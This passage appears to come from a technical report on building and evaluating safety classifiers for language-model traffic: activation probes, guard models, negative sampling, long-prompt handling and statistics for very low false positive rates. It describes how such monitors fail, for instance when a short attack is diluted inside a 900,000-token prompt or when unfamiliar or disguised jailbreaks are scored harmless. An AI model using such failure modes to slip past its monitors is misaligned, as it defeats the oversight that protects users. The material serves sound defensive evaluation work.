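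Adding more negatives of a kind the probe already handles may help little. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers. They compared balanced training sets with sets that had the same positives but many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). The extra negatives raised AUC by about 0.05 on both tasks when there were one to ten positives, but by at most 0.007 when there were 50 to 150.

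Recall at a 1% false positive rate followed a less regular pattern. The gain on spam fell from 9.3 percentage points to 1.5 as the number of positives grew, while the gain on dishonesty stayed at about 3 or 4 points. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives reduced recall by 3 to 6 points. The Gemini probes had far more positives than these experiments used, so a few thousand more prompts from the same product would probably help less than a new kind of negative.

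### Prompts of 900,000 tokens

The training data had no long negative prompts. Those in the test set averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks had fewer than 10,000. The team made the long negatives by attaching public codebases to short coding requests. It made long attacks in a similar way, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last codebase.

A probe scores each token and then has to combine the scores into one for the whole prompt. How it does this matters far more for a long prompt than for a short one:

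- A linear probe with mean pooling averages the scores of all tokens. An attack of 100 tokens contributes only one part in 9,000 to the average of a 900,000-token prompt.
- An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns which tokens deserve more weight. A huge number of harmless tokens can still drown out a few harmful ones.
- A MultiMax probe has several sets of weights, called heads. It takes the highest score from each head and adds them together, so harmless text cannot dilute an attack.
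- The selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result.

Taking the highest score creates the opposite problem, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high one. If each 1,000 tokens of harmless text had an independent 0.7% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 900,000-token prompt would be 1 − 0.993⁹⁰⁰, or 99.8%. Passages in a real codebase are not independent, so the actual rates were lower, but for some probes they were still very high.

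| Probe | Long prompts in training | False positives, long ordinary prompts | Missed long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | No | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention | No | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Selected | No | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| MultiMax, standard number of heads | No | 7.76% | 0.4% |
| Attention in training, highest scores in use | No | 43.97% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | No | 82.14% | 0.0% |
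| Attention | Yes | 1.17% | 1.34% |

The plain attention probe had no false alarms on long ordinary prompts only because it hardly ever flagged long prompts, including attacks. A false positive rate on a new kind of negative therefore means little without the recall on attacks of the same length.

The two rows for the plain attention probe show the effect of the data most clearly. Adding long prompts to its training set cut missed long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34% and raised false alarms on long ordinary prompts to only 1.17%. However, the paper does not report a test of adding long negatives without long attacks, so the gain cannot be credited to the negatives alone. The team also had to use smaller batches for this probe, which may have affected the result.

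Changing only how a probe combined its scores also had a large effect. When the team switched an attention-trained probe to taking the highest scores, its false positive rate on long ordinary prompts rose from 0.0% to 43.97%, while the share of long attacks it missed fell from 87.88% to zero. The selected probe avoided both extremes without training on long prompts. Its false positive rate on them was almost the same as that of the attention probe trained with long data, but it missed about twice as many long attacks.

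A good probe design can therefore make up for some of the missing negatives, but a developer still needs long negatives to tell which designs work. The MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged only 1.12% of short ordinary prompts, so its failure on long ones would have been hard to predict. Results for such probes also varied widely between training runs, and the validation set had no long prompts that could have ruled out a bad run. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might have helped them choose better runs.

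Google DeepMind deliberately kept the validation set different from the test set, to see how well the probes worked on unfamiliar prompts. A developer preparing a product has less reason to keep the two sets different. Adding long negatives to the validation set means running the finished probe on them, which takes much less work than training on them.

### Storing activations

Training the attention probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations did not fit in the processors' memory, so the team had to build a system that loaded them in parts. The extra cost is a serious obstacle during research, when many probes are trained. The team trained 100 versions of each probe and used AlphaEvolve, an automated search, to try about 2,500 designs. The cost is a weaker reason to leave long negatives out of the final probe's training data, because a developer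 may train that probe only a few times.

For short prompts, the team ran the language model once, stored the activations on disk and loaded them all before training. Each update used the entire training set, so the probe trained on the same 1,206 ordinary prompts in each of its 1,000 single-update epochs. The team used a fixed sample because loading the activations once was easier than loading them repeatedly during training.

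Per-epoch resampling would have required far more storage. Suppose the model produces 4,000 numbers for each token at the layer the probe reads, and each number takes two bytes. A prompt of 1,000 tokens then needs 8 megabytes. The table shows how much storage different pools of ordinary prompts would need, and how likely each pool is to include a kind of negative that makes up 20 in a million, such as the beekeepers' questions in the earlier example.

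| Ordinary prompts stored | Storage | Chance of including the rare kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1,206, used in every epoch | 10 gigabytes | 2.4% |
| 20,000, with a new sample from them each epoch | 160 gigabytes | 33% |
| 1.2 million, with no repeats in 1,000 epochs | 9.6 terabytes | Almost 100% |

The middle option is a reasonable compromise for short prompts, but it is much harder to use for long ones, because a single prompt of 900,000 tokens would take up 7.2 gigabytes, almost as much as all 1,206 short prompts combined.

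Kramár and colleagues saw little or no overfitting on their validation sets, despite training for many epochs. This suggests that repeating the same negatives did not harm the probe's performance on short ordinary prompts. The validation sets contained no hard or long negatives, so the result does not apply to them.

Storing activations is also less attractive when a probe uses many layers of the model, because the space needed grows with the number of layers. Anthropic's 2026 probes use many layers, and according to the Gemini paper, Cunningham and colleagues recommend running the language model during training instead. When the model runs on every batch, training on a new negative takes no more computation than repeating an old one, so resampling needs only a larger supply of labelled prompts.

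## Guard models tested at very low false positive rates

The Gemini probe looked better than the prompted language model on hard negatives but worse on ordinary prompts. Rankings can also change on the same test examples when the metric changes. A developer comparing ways to choose negatives therefore needs a metric that reflects the false positive rate at which the classifier will run. Two studies of guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe, show how much the choice of metric matters.

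### Rankings that reverse at strict thresholds

*Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares four detectors of toxic prompts. The paper's own detector, MULI, is a logistic regression on the scores that the language model Llama 2 (2023) gives to every possible first token of its answer. Tokens that usually begin a refusal tend to score higher after a toxic prompt, even if the model goes on to comply. A simpler version of MULI uses only the score for "Cannot" and needs no training. The other two are Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, and OpenAI's moderation service at the time.

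The main test set had 4,721 harmless prompts and 362 toxic ones (a base rate of 7.1%) from ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts. The table gives AUPRC, which is nearly the same as average precision, and recall at four false positive rates.

| Detector | AUPRC | Recall at 10% | Recall at 1% | Recall at 0.1% | Recall at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | 91.3 | 98.3% | 81.2% | 42.5% | 24.0% |
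| Llama Guard | 70.1 | 90.9% | 49.7% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| OpenAI moderation | 63.1 | 86.2% | 39.0% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| "Cannot" only | 54.0 | 70.7% | 34.0% | 8.3% | 5.5% |

MULI ranked first throughout, but the other three reversed their order between false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%. Ranking by AUPRC gave the same order as at 1%, so it would have misled a developer who needed the lower rate.

But the reversal depends on very few prompts. A false positive rate of 0.1% allows only four false alarms on this test set, and at that rate the three detectors caught 19, 22 and 30 toxic prompts. A rate of 0.01% allows no false alarms, so each detector's threshold has to be above the highest score it gives any harmless prompt. MULI's highest-scoring harmless prompt was a request for sexually suggestive lines, which other annotators might have labelled differently.

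The choice of metric also affected conclusions about training data. When Hu and colleagues increased MULI's training set from 100 prompts to 1,000, AUPRC rose from 83.2 to 86.1, but recall at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 32.9% to 27.9%. That drop amounts to 18 prompts and could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger on a second test set, which has 5,221 harmless prompts and 1,798 toxic ones from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Training MULI on ToxicChat instead of LMSYS-Chat-1M lowered AUPRC on this set only from 98.2 to 95.9, but lowered recall at the same false positive rate from 66.9% to 31.3%.

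A guard model that does well at a 0.1% false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms at a realistic base rate. At that threshold, about 97% of MULI's flags on the ToxicChat test set would be correct. If its recall and false positive rate stayed the same on 10 million exchanges, 100 of them positive, about 0.4% of its flags would be correct.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested whether guard models do better when they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 128,000 safety examples with written reasoning, then ran it with and without reasoning on nine public test sets. In both cases, they used the probability of the word "Unsafe" rather than "Safe" as the verdict for the score. They also tested Lynx-8B, which checks whether an answer adds information that isn't in its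 source.

The table gives averages weighted by the size of each test set. ROC area is the AUC used in earlier sections.

| Measure | Safety, with reasoning | Safety, without | Invented information, with reasoning | Invented information, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 71.9% |
| ROC area | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.876 | 0.843 |
| Recall at 5% false positives | 46.0% | 62.6% | 60.5% | 59.0% |
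| Recall at 3% false positives | 32.2% | 54.8% | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 13.8% | 40.0% | 35.4% | 46.5% |

Reasoning improved accuracy on both tasks but reduced recall at a 1% false positive rate. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the safety model's recall was 3.7% with reasoning and 19.8% without. The safety model's ROC area was also lower with reasoning, but Lynx-8B's was higher, even though reasoning lowered its recall at strict thresholds.

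Accuracy was misleading because it was measured at a threshold of 0.5, where the safety model with reasoning wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless examples. At that rate, a classifier would raise about 1.5 million false alarms in 10 million harmless exchanges.

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss of recall to overconfidence. Reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, including the wrong ones. In one case, the probability that a harmless prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. If more than 1% of negatives score 0.99 or higher, keeping the false positive rate at or below 1% requires a threshold above 0.99, and the classifier misses every attack that scores below the threshold.

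Three models designed to reason showed the same pattern on the safety tests without extra training. At a 1% false positive rate, one of them, QwQ-32B, had an average recall of 8.1% with reasoning and 31.7% without. On questions about COVID-19 research, however, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at that rate from 26.6% to 70.6%, and averaging its scores with and without reasoning raised it further, to 79.2%. But for Qwen-32B on the safety tests, the averaged score had a lower recall (33.0%) than the score without reasoning (36.1%).

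Recall at a low false positive rate also depends on how a model's confidence is measured. When QwQ-32B stated its confidence from 0 to 100, its recall without reasoning was 10.0% at a 1% false positive rate. Using the probability of the verdict word from the same prompts raised recall to 30.6%. Chegini and colleagues suggest that stated confidences take too few distinct values to set a precise threshold.

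These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The results also don't rule out using reasoning in the second stage of a cascade, which can tolerate a higher false positive rate because it processes only a small share of traffic.

### What ordinary ROC area hides

An ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. If r(f) is the recall at false positive rate f, the ordinary ROC area is

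∫ r(f) df, from f = 0 to f = 1

False positive rates below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so raising recall from zero to 100% in that region alone would add at most 0.001 to the area under the curve. Rates above 10%, which would be useless for screening, take up nine-tenths of the axis.

In their 2025 study of classifiers that reuse the guarded model's computations, Cunningham and colleagues instead put the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale and measured the area from 0.001 to 0.1. Dividing by the width of that range turns the area into an average recall:

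log-scaled area = (1 / ln 100) × ∫ r(f) / f df, from f = 0.001 to f = 0.1

The metric weights false positive rates from 0.1% to 1% as heavily as those from 1% to 10%. The team preferred it to recall at a single false positive rate, which they considered too noisy.

The next table compares two hypothetical classifiers. We assume that recall changes linearly on the logarithmic scale between the points shown and reaches 100% when the classifier flags everything.

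| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at 0.1% false positives | 60% | 20% |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 70% | 60% |
| Recall at 10% false positives | 80% | 95% |
| Ordinary ROC area | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Log-scaled area, 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

B has a larger ordinary ROC area because of its recall at high false positive rates, but A has a larger log-scaled area and catches three times as many attacks at a 0.1% false positive rate.

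The log-scaled range suits the first stage of a cascade, which may pass on several percent of traffic. But it stops at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is far too high for a final decision when one exchange in 100,000 is harmful. In the ten-million illustration, the final decision needed a rate of about nine in a million, more than 100 times lower. A developer could extend the range down to 0.001%, but would need a much larger test set to measure recall there.

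### Keeping all the test negatives

A test set rarely has the same base rate as live traffic. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) recommends measuring recall and the false positive rate on as many examples as possible, then calculating precision from those two rates and the base rate expected in deployment. The paper argues against discarding positives or negatives to make the test set match that base rate.

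The adjustment can change how classifiers rank, because precision, F1 and average precision all depend on the base rate. Suppose a strict classifier has 50% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01%, while a loose one has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1%. At a base rate of 10%, the loose classifier has the higher F1, 0.90 compared with 0.67. At a base rate of 0.1%, its F1 falls to 0.15, while the strict classifier's is still 0.63.

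Average precision can reverse a ranking in the same way, even though it covers every threshold. This can happen only if the two classifiers' ROC curves cross. If one classifier has higher recall at every false positive rate, it also has higher precision at every level of recall, whatever the base rate. Because rankings can reverse, Brabec and colleagues suggest plotting each metric over a range of base rates instead of reporting one number.

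They also measured how much noise discarding negatives adds. They used a standard image classifier to find photographs of agamas, a kind of lizard, which made up 0.1% of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet. They estimated precision at a base rate of 1% in two ways, by adjusting the results from the full set and by discarding negatives until 5,000 images remained. They repeated the second method 30 times with different random samples, and the precision-recall curves varied considerably.

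Results on the smaller sets are noisier because those sets contain few false alarms. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the full set has about 50, but a random tenth of the negatives has about five and could easily have two or eight. The set of 5,000 contains all the positives, so the extra noise comes entirely from discarding negatives.

Brabec and colleagues prove that if the confidence intervals for recall and the false positive rate each extend 10% above and below the estimate, the range of possible precision is at most 10 percentage points wide, whatever the base rate. If the interval for the false positive rate extends 50% either way, the limit grows to 50 points. The false positive rate still has to be measured on harmless examples like those in live traffic.

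### How many harmless exchanges a test needs

A test with no false alarms does not show that a classifier never raises them. If its true false positive rate is u, the chance of seeing none in n random negatives is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Showing that a guard model's false positive rate is below 0.001% takes about 300,000 ordinary negatives with no false alarms. Even with no false alarms, a test with 5,000 negatives can only show that the rate is below about 0.06%.

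The Clopper-Pearson bound extends this calculation to tests with some errors. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, use it to limit the share of attacks that a language model misses when it judges exchanges by written instructions. The same bound works for false alarms:

| False alarms seen | Highest plausible rate | Negatives needed to show a rate below 0.001% |
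|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1.05 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1.7 million |

A classifier's actual false positive rate must be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. At a rate of 0.001%, a classifier raises an average of three false alarms in 300,000 negatives and has only a 5% chance of raising none. At 0.0002%, its chance of raising none is about 55%.

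Estimating a guard model's false positive rate takes many more negative examples than showing that the rate is below a limit. The estimate's relative standard error is about one divided by the square root of the number of false positives, so a 95% confidence interval of about ±20% requires roughly 100 false positives. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, that takes about 10 million negative examples.

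To estimate the false positive rate on 10 million exchanges, labellers only need to read the flagged ones, because only those can be false positives. At a rate of 0.001%, with 90% recall and 100 positives in the traffic, they would read about 190 exchanges. The positives that the classifier missed barely affect the estimate, because almost all exchanges are negatives. They do affect recall, so measuring recall requires a separate set of known positives.

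Testing several classifiers increases the chance that one passes by luck. Jawad and colleagues therefore divide the permitted chance of error among the classifiers. For three classifiers and an overall confidence of 95%, the upper bound on the false positive rate after n negatives with no false alarms rises from 3.0/n to 4.1/n, so the test needs about 410,000 negatives instead of 300,000.

They also use separate data to write the instructions, choose among them and run the final test. They certified missed-attack rates of at most 10%, 20% or 30%, with 90% confidence, which takes far fewer examples than certifying a false positive rate of 0.001%. Even so, when they chose from a fixed set of 20 candidate instructions, none qualified in four of twelve prompt-injection settings. A certificate also assumes that future exchanges resemble the test exchanges, so a change in users or attacks can invalidate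 it.

### Hard negatives and unfamiliar sources

A small set of hard negatives is not a reliable substitute for millions of ordinary ones, even though hard negatives produce more false alarms per example. As with the Gemini probe, a classifier that does better on hard negatives may still raise more false alarms on traffic. Hard negatives can help estimate the overall false alarm rate only if the developer knows what share of traffic they represent and also samples the rest, as Mussmann and colleagues did with question pairs.

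Tests also need attacks from sources absent from the training set. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, collected jailbreaks and harmless prompts from nine public sources. When they mixed the sources and split them at random, LightGBM, a set of decision trees that uses word and character frequencies, came within one F1 point of Gemma-2B, a fine-tuned language model. On text disguised with misspellings, digits and invisible characters, LightGBM was more than 26 points ahead.

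The team then trained the classifiers on four sources and tested them on the other five. Every classifier that relied on word and character frequencies had an F1 below 0.43, and 72% of the unfamiliar attacks were confidently scored as harmless. A cascade would not have passed these attacks to its next stage.

This last test is informative about missed attacks but provides very little information about false alarms. Only about 100 of its 3,296 prompts were negative, so even zero false positives would show only that the false positive rate was below about 3%. F1 is also a poor metric when 97% of prompts are positive, because a program that flagged every prompt would score about 0.98, whereas the team's cascade scored 0.573.

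### A fair comparison of the three methods

To find out whether fixed downsampling, per-epoch resampling or hard-negative mining works best for a screening classifier, a developer could use the following procedure:

1. Divide the data into training, validation, threshold and test sets. Take the test traffic from a later period, and keep near-duplicates in the same set, as Hu and colleagues did when they grouped similar prompts before splitting LMSYS-Chat-1M.
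2. Train the same type of classifier with each method, using the same positives, number of updates and ratio of positives to negatives in each batch. Mix random negatives with the mined ones.
3. Allow each method the same number of tuning runs on the validation set.
4. Repeat the training with several random seeds, drawing new negatives each time.
5. Set each classifier's threshold on ordinary traffic from the threshold set, at target false positive rates such as 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%.
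6. Run all the classifiers on the untouched test traffic, and label what they flag without telling labellers which classifier flagged it.
7. Measure recall on known positives, including some from sources that no classifier trained on. Report precision over a range of plausible base rates.

Training each classifier for the same number of updates separates the effect of the negatives from the effect of longer training. But mining negatives also requires searching for examples and labeling them, so a second comparison, which may favor a different method, should give each method the same total budget for labels and computation.

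Several seeds are necessary because differences between runs can be as large as the effect being measured. When Cunningham and colleagues retrained 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers of a model, they found no clear trend, and any improvement was within the variation between runs. Results may vary most with fixed downsampling, because a single draw determines which negatives are used throughout training.

The negatives used to set the threshold have to be numerous and resemble live traffic. A threshold chosen on a public collection may give a different false positive rate in production, as Anthropic found with WildChat. At a target rate of 0.001%, 10 million negatives place the threshold near the hundredth-highest score, while 100,000 place it near the highest. A developer with only 1 million exchanges could compare the methods at 0.01% instead, where the threshold again depends on about 100 false alarms.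 If the false positive rates on the test traffic still differ, the developer should compare recall across a range of rates. A single weighted error, like the one Google DeepMind used, would also depend on the chosen weights.

The known positives shouldn't come only from exchanges that one of the competing classifiers flagged, because the set would leave out attacks that classifier misses. At 80% recall, the standard error of the recall estimate is 4 percentage points with 100 positives, which is too large to detect most differences between sampling methods, and 1.3 points with 1,000 positives.

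Testing every classifier on the same positives makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, out of 1,000 positives, one classifier catches 65 that another misses, and the second catches 35 that the first misses. Their recall differs by 3 points, with a standard error of about 1 point. That standard error accounts only for the choice of test positives, so the developer also has to check that the difference persists across training seeds.
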